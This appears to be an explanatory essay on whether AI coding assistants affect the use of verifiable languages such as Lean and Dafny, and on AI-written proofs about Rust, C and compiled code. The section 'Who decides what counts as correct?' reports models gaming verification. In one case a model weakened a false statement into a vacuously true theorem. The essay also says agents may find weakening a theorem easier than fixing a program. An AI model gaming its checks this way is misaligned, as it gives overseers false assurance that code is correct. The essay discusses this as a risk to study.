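Much of TypeScript's rise looks like a shift from JavaScript. If the two rows are added together, JavaScript and TypeScript grew by 45%, slightly less than Python, though this counts people who used both languages twice. GitHub describes a decade-long move towards typed JavaScript and notes that nearly every major web framework now creates TypeScript projects by default. Developers had a reason to switch long before AI assistants, because large JavaScript programs are hard to maintain. Anders Hejlsberg started work on TypeScript in 2012 to solve that problem, according to GitHub's *TypeScript’s rise in the AI era* (2025).

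GitHub also credits AI for the change in languages, arguing that a strict type system makes an assistant's code more reliable. This is plausible, since a compiler error gives an agent a specific problem to fix. But GitHub's evidence is a correlation between the spread of AI tools and that change, and the default settings of web frameworks changed over the same period.

Python grew quickly too. Its share in the Stack Overflow survey rose by seven percentage points between 2024 and 2025 (*2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low*, 2025). One explanation is that people build AI products in Python, whatever an assistant recommends. But only about 582,000 new Python repositories on GitHub, 6% of all new Python repositories there, were tagged as AI projects. These tagged projects can't account for much of the growth, though many AI projects have no such tag.

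Newcomers probably matter more to any shift in language choice than established developers do. Over 36 million people joined GitHub in the year to August 2025, and nearly 80% of new users tried its Copilot assistant within their first week. But most beginners would have started with a popular language even without an assistant.

Language rankings hardly changed in the year when coding agents became popular. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), JavaScript leads at 62%, down from 66% a year earlier, and Python is at 58%. The top ten languages are mostly the same as before. These figures come from volunteers who report which languages they have used. The 2025 survey asked about "extensive development work", which is harder to interpret when an agent writes the code, because someone could now do extensive work in Rust without being able to write it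 themselves.

Rust ranked 12th in the 2026 survey. It had ranked 14th in 2023, according to the Rust Foundation's *Why Rust is emerging as developers' favourite programming language* (2024). Its steady growth began before coding agents were common. A survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found that Rust usage reached a record in 2023.

The TIOBE index, which estimates popularity from search-engine activity, is a poor guide to shifts in developers' language choices because it moves faster than programmers change languages. Rust reached its highest TIOBE rank to date in June 2026 (Ticong, 2026, *TIOBE Index June 2026*) but had dropped out of the top ten by November (*Indice TIOBE de novembre 2026*, 2026). Python lost a full percentage point between May and June.

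### Looking for Lean and Dafny in the figures

The lowest entry in the language chart from Stack Overflow (2025) is Fortran, which 1.3% of respondents wanted to use. The chart includes none of the five verifiable languages, so the survey can't show whether their use has changed.

GitHub's 2025 report lists the fastest-growing languages among those with at least 1,000 monthly contributors. The list includes Typst, a typesetting language with about 3,600 developers, and ends with TypeScript, which grew 67%. Lean, Rocq, Dafny and F* are absent, so each of them either had fewer than 1,000 monthly contributors or grew more slowly than TypeScript. Their use could still have changed a great deal. Lean, for example, could have doubled from 400 monthly contributors to 800 without appearing on the list. Verus would not appear however fast it grew, because GitHub counts its programs as Rust.

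Counting projects independently has become harder. *GitHub Language Trends*, a site by guenhter, calculates language shares from GitHub's public record of events. Each event included the repository's main language until September 2025, when GitHub removed that information and the site had to change its method. A jump in late 2025 could therefore come from the new method rather than from agents. The site also drops repositories with fewer than ten events in a month, which would exclude many small verification projects.

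The clearest sign of growth is the amount of Lean code. The four AI-written libraries that Asher and Pellegrino measured have more than four times as many lines as Mathlib. This is evidence against the idea that assistants avoid Lean even when users ask for it. But a few people directing many agents can produce millions of lines, so the line count is weak evidence of how many developers have taken up the language. Most of the code is also mathematics.

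### Rewrites that AI made affordable

Two large rewrites in 2026 moved existing software into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one of them converted Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig. Claude converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising. Zig programmers manage memory by hand, so moving to Rust lets the compiler catch dangling pointers that Zig's compiler would have accepted.

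GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. One engineer drove most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer said the AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

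In both projects, people chose Rust, and the agents made that choice practical. A company that would have kept its old language for lack of time can now switch. If many companies do this, assistants could increase the amount of software written in strict languages, even though they often default to Python.

Both successes were at companies with an interest in publicising them. GitHub sells Copilot, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun. Failed rewrites get less attention. Rewrites also suit agents unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do.

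Ordinary Rust code is not formally verified. Rewriting a program in Dafny or Lean would also require someone to write specifications, which ordinary code doesn't contain. But a team that has moved to Rust can later add Verus proofs to the most important parts of its code.

### Half of a feedback loop

Gu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which more use of a language leads to more training text, then better output, then more use. They tested only the step from training text to better output.

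Five models attempted 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, in each of nine languages. They had one attempt per problem and saw no error messages. The table gives the results for the best model and one of the weaker ones, along with the number of GitHub repositories with over 100 stars as a measure of each language's popularity.

| Language | Repositories | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini |
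|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 79.8% | 42.0% |
| Go | 45,000 | 76.8% | 39.2% |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71.2% | 24.0% |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24.3% | 1.2% |
| Racket | 450 | 20.8% | 2.0% |

Both models clearly did better in more popular languages, but extra text seems to help less and less. Go has about a quarter as many repositories as Python, yet both models did almost as well in Go. They did far worse in Erlang and Racket.

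Some of that collapse may come from the test itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none of the 3,011 problems in Erlang, including 765 easy ones, and 2,918 of its programs failed to compile. A mismatch between the model's answers and the format LeetCode expects could cause this. An agent that could read the compiler's messages would also have fixed many such errors. All five models are old now, and newer ones have much less trouble with rare languages. GPT-5.5 used no more tokens in OCaml than in Java.

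Gu and colleagues also had coding tools build 17 small web applications with six combinations of frameworks. With the popular combinations, the tools built most of the applications successfully, often within three attempts. They failed far more often with less common combinations, such as Svelte with FastAPI and SolidJS with Actix, where many applications took more than five attempts or never worked. In a separate set of harder projects, those using niche technologies often needed 5 to 10 rounds of human help, compared with one or two for those using mainstream ones. Gu and colleagues call this extra work an "AI productivity tax".

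An added burden on using a language can change which language developers choose, but the study didn't measure whether this one does, and nobody in it chose a language for a real project. In *How AI is reshaping developer choice*, GitHub argues that such a shift can happen because developers come to associate certain technologies with convenience and choose them again. Its main example is TypeScript's rise, which has other explanations.

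### When the loop locks in

A small model shows what the loop would need in order to push out a language. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose 1,000 developers start a project each year and could use either a verifiable language, V, or a popular one, P. In the first year 100 choose V and 900 choose P. Assistants then train on that year's projects, and the quality of their output in each language is:

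```
quality = text / (text + K)
```

Text is the number of projects in the language, and K is the amount of text at which an assistant reaches half its best possible quality. A small K means that the assistant learns from few examples. The ratio of V projects to P projects then changes each year:

```
next V/P = current V/P × b × (quality in V / quality in P)
```

b represents every factor except the assistant, such as libraries, training and the value of a proof. If b is above 1, V's share would grow if assistants wrote both languages equally well.

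If K = 100 and b = 1.2, quality is 100/200 = 0.5 in V and 900/1,000 = 0.9 in P. This multiplies the ratio by 1.2 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.67, so 69 developers choose V the next year. Assistants then have less V code to learn from, so the next drop is proportionally larger. The table compares this case with four others.

| Developers choosing V, out of 1,000 | Start | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
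|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality in both languages, b = 1.2 | 100 | 118 | 161 | 217 |
| K = 100, b = 1.2 | 100 | 69 | 15 | 0 |
| K = 10, b = 1.2 | 100 | 109 | 132 | 164 |
| K = 100, b = 1.2, 400 synthetic V projects a year | 100 | 110 | 134 | 165 |
| Equal quality in both languages, b = 0.8 | 100 | 82 | 54 | 35 |

With K = 100, V disappears even though developers would otherwise have moved towards it. This lock-in depends on how many developers start with V. If about 274 or more of the 1,000 had done so, V would have grown under the same formula.

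Synthetic data breaks the loop because V's training text no longer depends on how many people use V. In this example, 200 synthetic projects a year would hold V at 100 developers, and more would let it grow. The calculation assumes that a synthetic project is as useful for training an assistant as a human-written one, which is doubtful for large systems. A model that needs less text has the same effect, since V grows without synthetic data if K is below about 23.

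For short programs, the best current models look more like the K = 10 case. They have proved a thousand contest programs correct in Lean, with little human-written Lean of that kind to learn from. The small and older models that Gu and colleagues tested fit K = 100 better.

In the table, when K is 10, V grows every year, but after five years it has 53 fewer developers than it would have had if assistants were equally good at both languages. Growth in Lean's user base would therefore not prove that assistants don't harm it. A decline would not prove harm either, because V loses developers in the last row even though assistants treat the two languages alike.

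The formula leaves out the assistant's default language. If an assistant writes excellent V but never proposes it, V would lose some developers whatever the value of K. The formula also assumes that developers respond fully to differences in quality, but existing code, colleagues and deadlines tie real teams to a language.

### Reasons that are older than assistants

The proof assistant Rocq dates from 1989, and GitHub released the first preview of Copilot in 2021. In the more than thirty years between, proof assistants remained specialist tools even though they had no competition from AI-written Python.

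Labour is the most obvious reason, starting with writing the specification. The specification for `Largest` fits into two postconditions, but it isn't clear what one would be for a page that recommends films. Even people who have already chosen Dafny often skip this work, as the files without postconditions in *DafnyBench* show. Proofs are becoming easier to produce, which reduces the labour, but people still need time to decide what to specify.

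A verifiable language also needs libraries. Gu and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Meyerovich and Rabkin, which found that libraries, existing code and community size influence language adoption more than a language's technical merits. A developer who needs to read a spreadsheet or take a card payment can find well-tested Python code for it in minutes. In Dafny, the same developer may have to write that code or connect to code in another language, which Dafny can't check.

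Few people can read formally verifiable languages, which matters even when an agent writes the code. According to ploeh blog, it is reasonable to choose a familiar language if you intend to review the agent's code. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% of those who develop with AI used it to generate code in areas they already knew. A verifier reduces how much code a reviewer has to read, but somebody on the team still has to understand the specification.

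#### A web application in Lean

An experiment from October 2026 shows how much Lean's library support has improved. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete blogging site with a database, user accounts and pages that update in the browser. RealWorld is a standard exercise that developers use to compare web technologies. The Lean version passed both of the exercise's test suites, one for the site and one for its programming interface.

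Its server code is also short, at 1,033 lines. The developer compared it with versions in TypeScript (1,267 lines), Go (1,371) and C# (2,396). Line counts depend on style and on how much the libraries do, so the comparison doesn't show that Lean is the easiest choice, but ordinary web code in Lean evidently doesn't have to be long.

The software around Lean is much less mature. Lean's standard library gained a web server only in April 2026, and the server is limited to a few thousand requests per second per process, mainly by a bug whose fix had not yet been released. One person, Paul Butcher, wrote ten of the eleven libraries the application uses, and the developer and Claude Code contributed fixes to six of the eleven. New versions of Lean come out every month and often break libraries. The developer considers the result "somewhat" ready for production and thinks these problems are tolerable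 for a small site that keeps its software versions fixed.

Claude Code wrote almost all of the application and most of the libraries. A missing library used to be a reason to avoid a language, but a developer who wants to use Lean can now ask an agent to write it. This can weaken one of the older barriers to using rare languages, which is the opposite of what the steering argument predicts.

Such libraries are new, and few people have used them. Butcher's libraries include instructions for agents to write theorems where possible and leave no proofs unfinished, and several of the libraries contain real proofs. But writing a site in Lean doesn't make it verified, because code without a theorem is only as reliable as its tests, and Lean can't check the C libraries that the application calls for encryption and database access. The developer says the site can "partly" be made correct by construction.

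This project shows that a determined developer can now build an ordinary application in Lean. But it was the work of one enthusiast who chose Lean before the agent wrote anything, so it isn't evidence of what an undecided developer would do.

### How much is left for AI to explain

In January 2025 GitHub had 409 repositories with Dafny code and over 15 million with Python, or about one for every 37,000. Even if assistants had turned away half of the Dafny projects that would otherwise have existed, an assumption very generous to the steering argument, they would account for only a factor of two in that 37,000-fold gap. Without them there would have been 818 Dafny repositories, or one for every 18,000 with Python.

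AI therefore explains almost none of why these languages are rare. It could still be slowing their growth, but that would depend on the small group of developers who have a reason to want a proof, know or could learn a suitable language, and are starting something new. A survey of 30,000 programmers might include very few of them.

Comparing developers who use assistants with those who don't would be misleading. GitHub's 2026 report found that new repositories with a configuration file for coding agents had eight times as many commits as the average new repository, but GitHub treats this as a correlation (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). Busy teams may be more likely to set up agents. Similarly, developers who adopt assistants early may be more willing to try Lean, which would make assistants appear to increase Lean use even if they had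 no effect.

A randomised trial would avoid this problem, and companies could run one by giving new agents to their teams in random order. Ordinary companies would start too few Dafny projects to measure an effect, so the trial would have to run at organisations that already verify software, such as cloud providers or makers of cryptographic libraries.

A small effect in absolute terms could still be serious for formally verifiable languages. Halving the number of new Dafny projects would hardly change the total amount of software in the world, but Dafny would lose half the people who might have written its next libraries.

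## Proving things about software written in popular languages

If an assistant writes Rust where a developer might have used Dafny, the software becomes harder to check only if nobody can prove things about the Rust code. A few years ago, most teams practically couldn't, because such proofs took experts years. AI agents can now write these proofs, so teams that choose a popular language no longer have to give up formal verification.

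There are three ways to get a proof about a program in a popular language. A developer can add specifications to the source code, rebuild the program in Lean and prove things about the Lean version, or leave the source alone and prove things about the compiled program.

### Specifications inside Python, Rust and C

Nagini lets a developer write specifications in Python. For the function that returns the largest element of a list, they look roughly like this:

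```python
def largest(xs: List[int]) -> int:
    Requires(Acc(list_pred(xs), 1/2))
    Requires(len(xs) > 0)
    Ensures(Acc(list_pred(xs), 1/2))
    Ensures(Forall(int, lambda k:
        Implies(0 <= k and k < len(xs), xs[k] <= Result())))
    Ensures(Exists(int, lambda k:
        0 <= k and k < len(xs) and xs[k] == Result()))
    ...
```

The last two `Ensures` lines are the same postconditions as in Dafny. The `Acc` lines with the fraction 1/2 let the function read the list but not change it, so it can't satisfy the postconditions by overwriting the list with zeros. The developer then adds invariants to the loop, runs the verifier and fixes whatever it rejects. Verus works in much the same way for Rust.

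Both tools accept only part of their host language. The proof also assumes that callers satisfy the preconditions, but unverified Python elsewhere in the program could still pass an empty list.

*Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?*, a 2025 paper by JetBrains researchers, tested how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write formally verified code. The model attempted short Python exercises that people had already solved and verified by hand in Dafny, Nagini or Verus. It had five runs per exercise, with up to five rounds of repair in each, and an exercise counted as solved if any run succeeded.

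| What the model had to write | Dafny (132 exercises) | Nagini (106) | Verus (55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the proof | 86% | 66% | 45% |
| Program and proof, from a specification and a description | 82% | 63% | 40% |
| Everything, from a description and some helper definitions | 61% | 42% | 24% |
| Everything, from a description alone | 29% | 15% | 15% |

The researchers attribute Dafny's lead to its greater popularity and larger amount of training text. The exercises differed between languages, though, and Nagini is less expressive than Dafny. After the team automatically converted its Dafny solutions to Nagini, people had to add invariants or adjust specifications in every program before the proofs worked.

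The errors suggest that the tools were part of the problem. Nagini's most common failure was a timeout, which gives a model little information about what to fix. The most common in Verus was a type error, such as using an ordinary array index where a specification needs Verus's unlimited integers. The scores in the last row are low partly because the check was strict, requiring the model's specification to imply the one written by the researchers.

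Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has verified 49 of 50 contest programs with unusually long proofs in Verus, so Rust developers can now get proofs for short functions without switching languages. There is much less evidence for Nagini, a verifier for Python.

C has similar tools. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about parts of liblzma, a widely used compression library. VST is a set of Rocq tools for proving things about C programs. People chose the specifications and models, and agents built the proofs, with 1,595 sessions on `lzma_decode` alone. The proofs cover memory safety and some of what the code computes. The work also exposed a case of undefined behaviour involving empty input, where the C standard puts no limits on what the program may do.

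### Rebuilding the program in Lean

An agent can also read a program in any language, write a Lean version and prove things about that version. Searching for bugs this way takes the least effort. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalise a software kit in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing system designs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes fixing bugs and race conditions. Developers use the Lean version here to reason about the original, and can throw it away afterwards.

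Developers can also ship the Lean version itself. Kim Morrison's *lean-zip* (2026), the compression library that kirancodes attacked, implements DEFLATE, the method used in zip files. Its central theorem is that decompression exactly undoes compression. That would also be true of two functions that return their input unchanged, so a useful library must follow the DEFLATE format as well. The many programs that use the C library zlib don't benefit from the proofs unless their developers switch to *lean-zip*.

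Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, tried this approach on a larger scale. They wanted agents to make programs faster without changing what the programs do. An agent writes a faster version of a function and proves that it always gives the same answer as the old one:

```
for every input x:  fast(x) = original(x)
```

The old function serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. In one exercise, the original function finds a whole-number square root by counting upwards until the square is too large. The agent replaced it with an algorithm from Mathlib, proved the two equal, and got a program 21 times as fast. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol found faster versions of 156 of Verina's 189 programs and proved them equal to the originals.

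This could also help when agents choose slow algorithms because they are easier to verify. An agent could verify the slow program first, then replace it with a fast one that provably gives the same answers.

Few real applications exist in Lean, so Ye and colleagues had to make some. Their system, Aqueduct, ports programs from C, C++, Go and Rust in several steps:

1. Three agents each port the whole program, using different strategies so that they make different mistakes.
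2. Three other agents write tests, aiming especially at inputs on which the ports disagree.
3. An ordinary program runs the original and the ports on these tests and picks the port that agrees best with the original.
4. Repair agents fix the remaining differences while the tests get harder.

They ported 40 programs from *ProgramBench*, the collection in which agents rebuild compiled programs, and ran hidden tests on the ports. The ports passed 16,345 of the 18,642 tests that the originals pass, or 88%. Ports by a single agent passed 68%.

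In 17 of the ported applications, agents then produced 92 faster functions, each with a proof. The typical function became about 1.4 times as fast, but whole applications sped up by only 12% on average, because they spent most of their running time elsewhere. The Lean applications were still on average almost seven times slower than the originals.

The proofs also connect the new Lean code only to the old Lean code. Only tests check whether the Lean code matches the original C or Rust, and roughly one in eight hidden tests failed. For a company with a working C program, replacing it with a slower copy that behaves slightly differently makes sense only if the proof is very valuable.

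### Proofs about the compiled program

A processor runs the machine instructions that a compiler produces from languages like C or Rust, and these instructions have a precise meaning that a proof assistant can represent. A proof about the instructions therefore applies to the program whatever language it was written in, and it doesn't require trusting the compiler.

The largest project of this kind is a collaboration between Anthropic and the verification company Theorem. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries.

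#### From a fuzz test to a theorem

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzz test is a small program that passes a stream of bytes to a library function, such as one that reads image files. The fuzzer runs this program with huge numbers of strange inputs and checks for crashes, but it can never try every possible input.

Anthropic and Theorem turned these existing tests into theorems automatically. In outline, each theorem has this form:

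```
for every input smaller than 64 MB:
    the compiled test program exits normally
```

Exiting normally rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Assertions are checks the programmer writes into the code, so a test with more of them gives a stronger theorem. The 123 libraries had 239 fuzz-test entry points in total.

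Claude then wrote proofs in Rocq about the instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design that is relatively simple to model. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. The proofs are too long for a person to read, but nobody needs to because Rocq checks them.

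The cost is harder to estimate. If Claude wrote every line, at about ten tokens a line, the finished proofs alone would be 1.8 billion tokens. That would cost about $9,000 at $5 per million output tokens, the price that Acher and Jézéquel assumed for their chess engines. Failed attempts, reasoning, reading or a higher price per token could easily multiply this many times over. Even at a hundred times that cost, the average would be around $7,000 per library, far less than the cost of years of expert work.

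#### What it found and what it covers

Trying to prove that a program never crashes is also a way to find bugs, because even one input that crashes it makes the theorem false. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One, a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, now has an official vulnerability number, CVE-2026-56132. Others were logic errors.

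In two cases, the project proved more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows RFC 1950, the standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python in Rust and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. To check that description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were all known edge cases.

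For most of the libraries, though, the guarantee covers only the functions that the fuzz tests call, on inputs below the size limit, in a simplified model of Linux. It leaves out problems caused by multiple threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, and faulty hardware. It also applies to the RISC-V version of each library, while most laptops, phones and servers use x86 or ARM processors. A proof about the RISC-V version is strong evidence about the source code, but it isn't a proof about the x86 or ARM version.

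Such a guarantee can be weak. The faulty function that returns 0 for `[-5, -2]` would still pass if it were translated into C and compiled, because it would never crash.

#### Other processors and stronger theorems

Other teams have started to fill these gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers an ordinary x86 Linux program from start to finish, including the standard C library built into it. Zellic, a security company, believes this is the first published proof of its kind. The x86 instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V, but far more people use it.

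Google DeepMind proved much stronger properties of Signal, the encrypted messaging app (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). They worked with the unmodified ARM machine code of Signal's reference library. One agent, guided by people, wrote the specifications in Lean, and other agents wrote the proofs. The theorems include forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, meaning that a conversation can become private again after keys are stolen.

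The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the theorems cover a small test program for one-to-one conversations, not the whole library.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) studies xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. xv6 runs on several processor cores that share memory, which makes proofs much harder. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and agents helped write about 1.6 million lines of Rocq in 102 days, including the time spent developing the method. That is about 240 lines of proof per line of source, compared with 23 for the hand-written proof of seL4, but the extra length hardly matters as long as a machine can check the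 proof.

### Why cheap proofs could make verification common

Kleppmann's prediction that AI will bring verification into the mainstream rests mainly on cost. He says most software isn't verified because the proofs would cost more than the bugs they prevent. The seL4 proof took about half a person-day per line of code, and he guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs.

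A hypothetical example illustrates how cheaper proofs would change the decision to verify software. Suppose a company has a 1,000-line module and pays an expert $600 a day. At half a day per line, the proof costs $300,000. Writing the specification takes another ten days, or $6,000. Verification is worthwhile only if the company expects bugs to cost it more than $306,000. If agents can write the proof for $2,000, that threshold falls to $8,000, three-quarters of which is for the specification.

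AI also increases the demand for proofs. Kleppmann would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it. He considers proofs especially well suited to language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Gavran (2026) adds in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that if writing programs becomes very fast, any further gains have to come from making sure they are correct.

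Kleppmann also points out that users often bear the cost of bugs, a problem that better models and cheaper proofs can't remove. If 90% of the damage in the example falls on users, the company has a financial reason to verify the module only when the total expected damage exceeds $80,000. Liability rules or demanding customers could make the company bear more of that cost.

A year later, the first half of the prediction looks right. Proofs have become much cheaper, and interest has grown quickly. Gavran points to a large rise in web searches for formal verification over two years, and Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks it is hard to deny that verification has gone mainstream. But searches and enthusiastic posts show interest rather than use, and most of the big projects were done by AI companies and verification firms, which have money, experts and a reason to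 publicise success. It is less clear whether ordinary companies will follow, and Kleppmann himself expects culture to become the main obstacle.

#### The case for Lean

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues in his February 2026 essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that people can't carefully review software as fast as AI produces it. So he wants AI to prove its work correct, and a small, open and independent checker to check the proofs. He proposes Lean for this role, which has the advantage that the same definition can run as a program and appear in a theorem.

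Lean can also serve as a common base for checking programs written in other languages. A slide deck from the project, Lean (2026), lists Aeneas, which translates Rust into Lean, and Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier built inside Lean. Kraken, a newer project, models the x64 instructions that most desktop processors run. Lean's kernel checks the final proof in tools like these, so users don't have to trust a separate SMT solver.

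De Moura has an obvious stake in Lean's success, but he also co-wrote Z3, the solver that Dafny relies on, so he knows the competing approach unusually well. In the slides, he concedes a serious weakness: generating proof obligations from programs inside a proof assistant has not scaled well so far in either Rocq or Lean.

The large projects support his general argument more than they support his choice of system. Google DeepMind used Lean for Signal, but the proofs about 123 libraries and the xv6 kernel are in Rocq. Any proof assistant with a small, reliable kernel seems to work.

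### Does the proof apply to the code that runs?

A proof about a Lean model applies to the real program only if the two behave alike. Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, consider a possible mismatch between them the main gap in proofs that a language model produces without supervision. When Claude translates TypeScript into Lean, it can leave out an error path, and Lean will still accept the proofs.

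In a test called SysMoBench, researchers asked Claude to write a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps several copies of its data consistent using a method called Raft. Claude produced essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Leading AI models wrote formal descriptions with nearly perfect syntax, but the descriptions matched the real code only about 46% of the time.

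How serious this objection is depends on how the developer obtained the proof:

| Approach | What the developer still has to trust |
|---|---|
| Specifications in Rust or Python | The verifier, and the compiler or interpreter |
| Lean model written by an AI | That the model matches the program |
| Lean code translated by fixed rules | The translation rules |
| Proof about compiled code | The model of the processor and operating system |

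Fixed translation rules are safer than a fresh translation by a language model, because correcting one rule fixes every program it affected. Serbanuta and colleagues used such rules for their thousand contest programs. Where only an AI-written translation is available, a developer can run it and the original on the same random inputs and compare the results, as Ye and colleagues did. This catches many mistakes but can't show that none remain.

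The objection is much weaker for compiled code. A single model of a processor can be used for every program that runs on it, so experts have good reason to check the model thoroughly. Leaving the program unchanged also avoids the risk of translating it wrongly.

### Who decides what counts as correct?

The risk of proving the wrong property, which also exists in Dafny, is greater when an agent writes both the specification and the proof. Weakening the theorem may be easier for the agent than fixing the program.

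Tolmach and Klaus cite a paper in which Cornish and colleagues asked a model to formalise a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model wrote a theorem in which *x* had to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem is vacuously true and Lean will accept a proof of it. In another study Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's formalisations of graduate-level mathematical statements passed Lean's syntax and type checks, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals.

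Asking a second model to review the specification helps only partly. In a test with Verus, the reviewing models missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

The best reply is to take the specification from something people already trust. Anthropic and Theorem used existing fuzz tests and, for zlib, a published standard, while Ye and colleagues used the original program. But a fuzz test usually checks for little more than crashes, most programs have no published standard, and an original program may be wrong. If an agent proves that a faster function always agrees with the faulty one, the faster function will also return 0 for `[-5, -2]`.

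For new software, someone still has to decide what it should do. Kleppmann accepts this but argues that writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand, and that AI can help translate between formal and ordinary language. This seems right for a sorting function or a file format, but less convincing for a tax calculator, where the hard part is working out what thousands of rules mean. A developer who writes ordinary code and tests for a tax calculator still has to answer the same questions, though less explicitly.

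### Security and full correctness

The theorems about the 123 libraries concern crashes and memory errors, but many important bugs cause neither. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) makes this point about logic bugs, which occur when software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. For example, a shop's software can let customers apply the same voucher twice and still run for years without crashing.

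Proofs of narrow properties are still valuable. Memory errors are among the most dangerous bugs in C, because attackers can often use them to take control of a computer. For a library that reads images from the internet, ruling them out may matter more than proving that every pixel is the right colour. Such proofs also don't need a separate specification for each program, so they are easy to produce in bulk.

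People can also prove stronger properties, as the Signal and zlib proofs show, but this takes more human work for each program. When a company says its software is "formally verified", a customer therefore has to ask which theorem it proved. Keles similarly complains that people use the phrase for very different things and that verified systems can still have bugs.

Some qualities of software can't be stated as a theorem. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes a secure messaging program that agents wrote mostly in SPARK. The verifier could check the program's encryption, but only a person could judge whether the windows looked acceptable and moved smoothly.

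### When a language designed for proof is still better

Developers now have little reason to rewrite an existing program in Dafny or Lean just to prove that it is memory-safe, because agents can work with the compiled code. For new software, they can still choose a language that makes the proof easier.

The advantage of a verifiable language such as Dafny is largest for a small component whose exact behaviour matters and which people will keep changing, such as one that calculates drug doses. In Dafny, the specification is next to the code, and the verifier checks each change, often in seconds. A proof about compiled code depends on the exact instructions, which even a new compiler version can change. Agents can repair the proof, but repairing hundreds of thousands of lines after every update is clumsy.

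Languages designed for proof can also leave out features that make proofs difficult, such as Rust's fixed-size integers. The messaging program in SPARK includes an encryption routine, X25519, and a verifier proved that it computes exactly the intended mathematical function. A person wrote both the code and the specification for the program's hash map, a structure for looking up values. Full correctness of this kind is a realistic goal in such languages today.

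Python has the weakest verification options of the popular languages, so a developer loses much more when an assistant picks Python than when it picks Rust. This matters because assistants use Python so often. Nagini supports only part of the language and often timed out in the JetBrains test. Proving things about the compiled program is also harder, because a Python script normally has no machine code of its own. The processor runs an interpreter that reads the script, so a proof would have to cover both. Claude's verified interpreter is a step toward such a proof, but it supports only part of the language.

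Developers can combine languages in one application. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* notes that Dafny can compile verified code to Python, Java, JavaScript, Go or C#. A team could write the dose calculation in Dafny and the rest of the application in Python, although the Dafny compiler itself has not been proved correct and its Python output can be slow.

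Hansen (2026), in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, thinks excellent proof assistants and capable models won't be enough, because ordinary engineers also have to know that provably correct code is possible and understand it well enough to at least ask for it. The 123 libraries are a partial counterexample, since outsiders could prove them crash-free without redesigning them or moving them to a new language. But an outsider can't know how a particular company's refunds are supposed to work. Developers have to specify such rules themselves, and an assistant that never mentions proof gives them no reason to do so.
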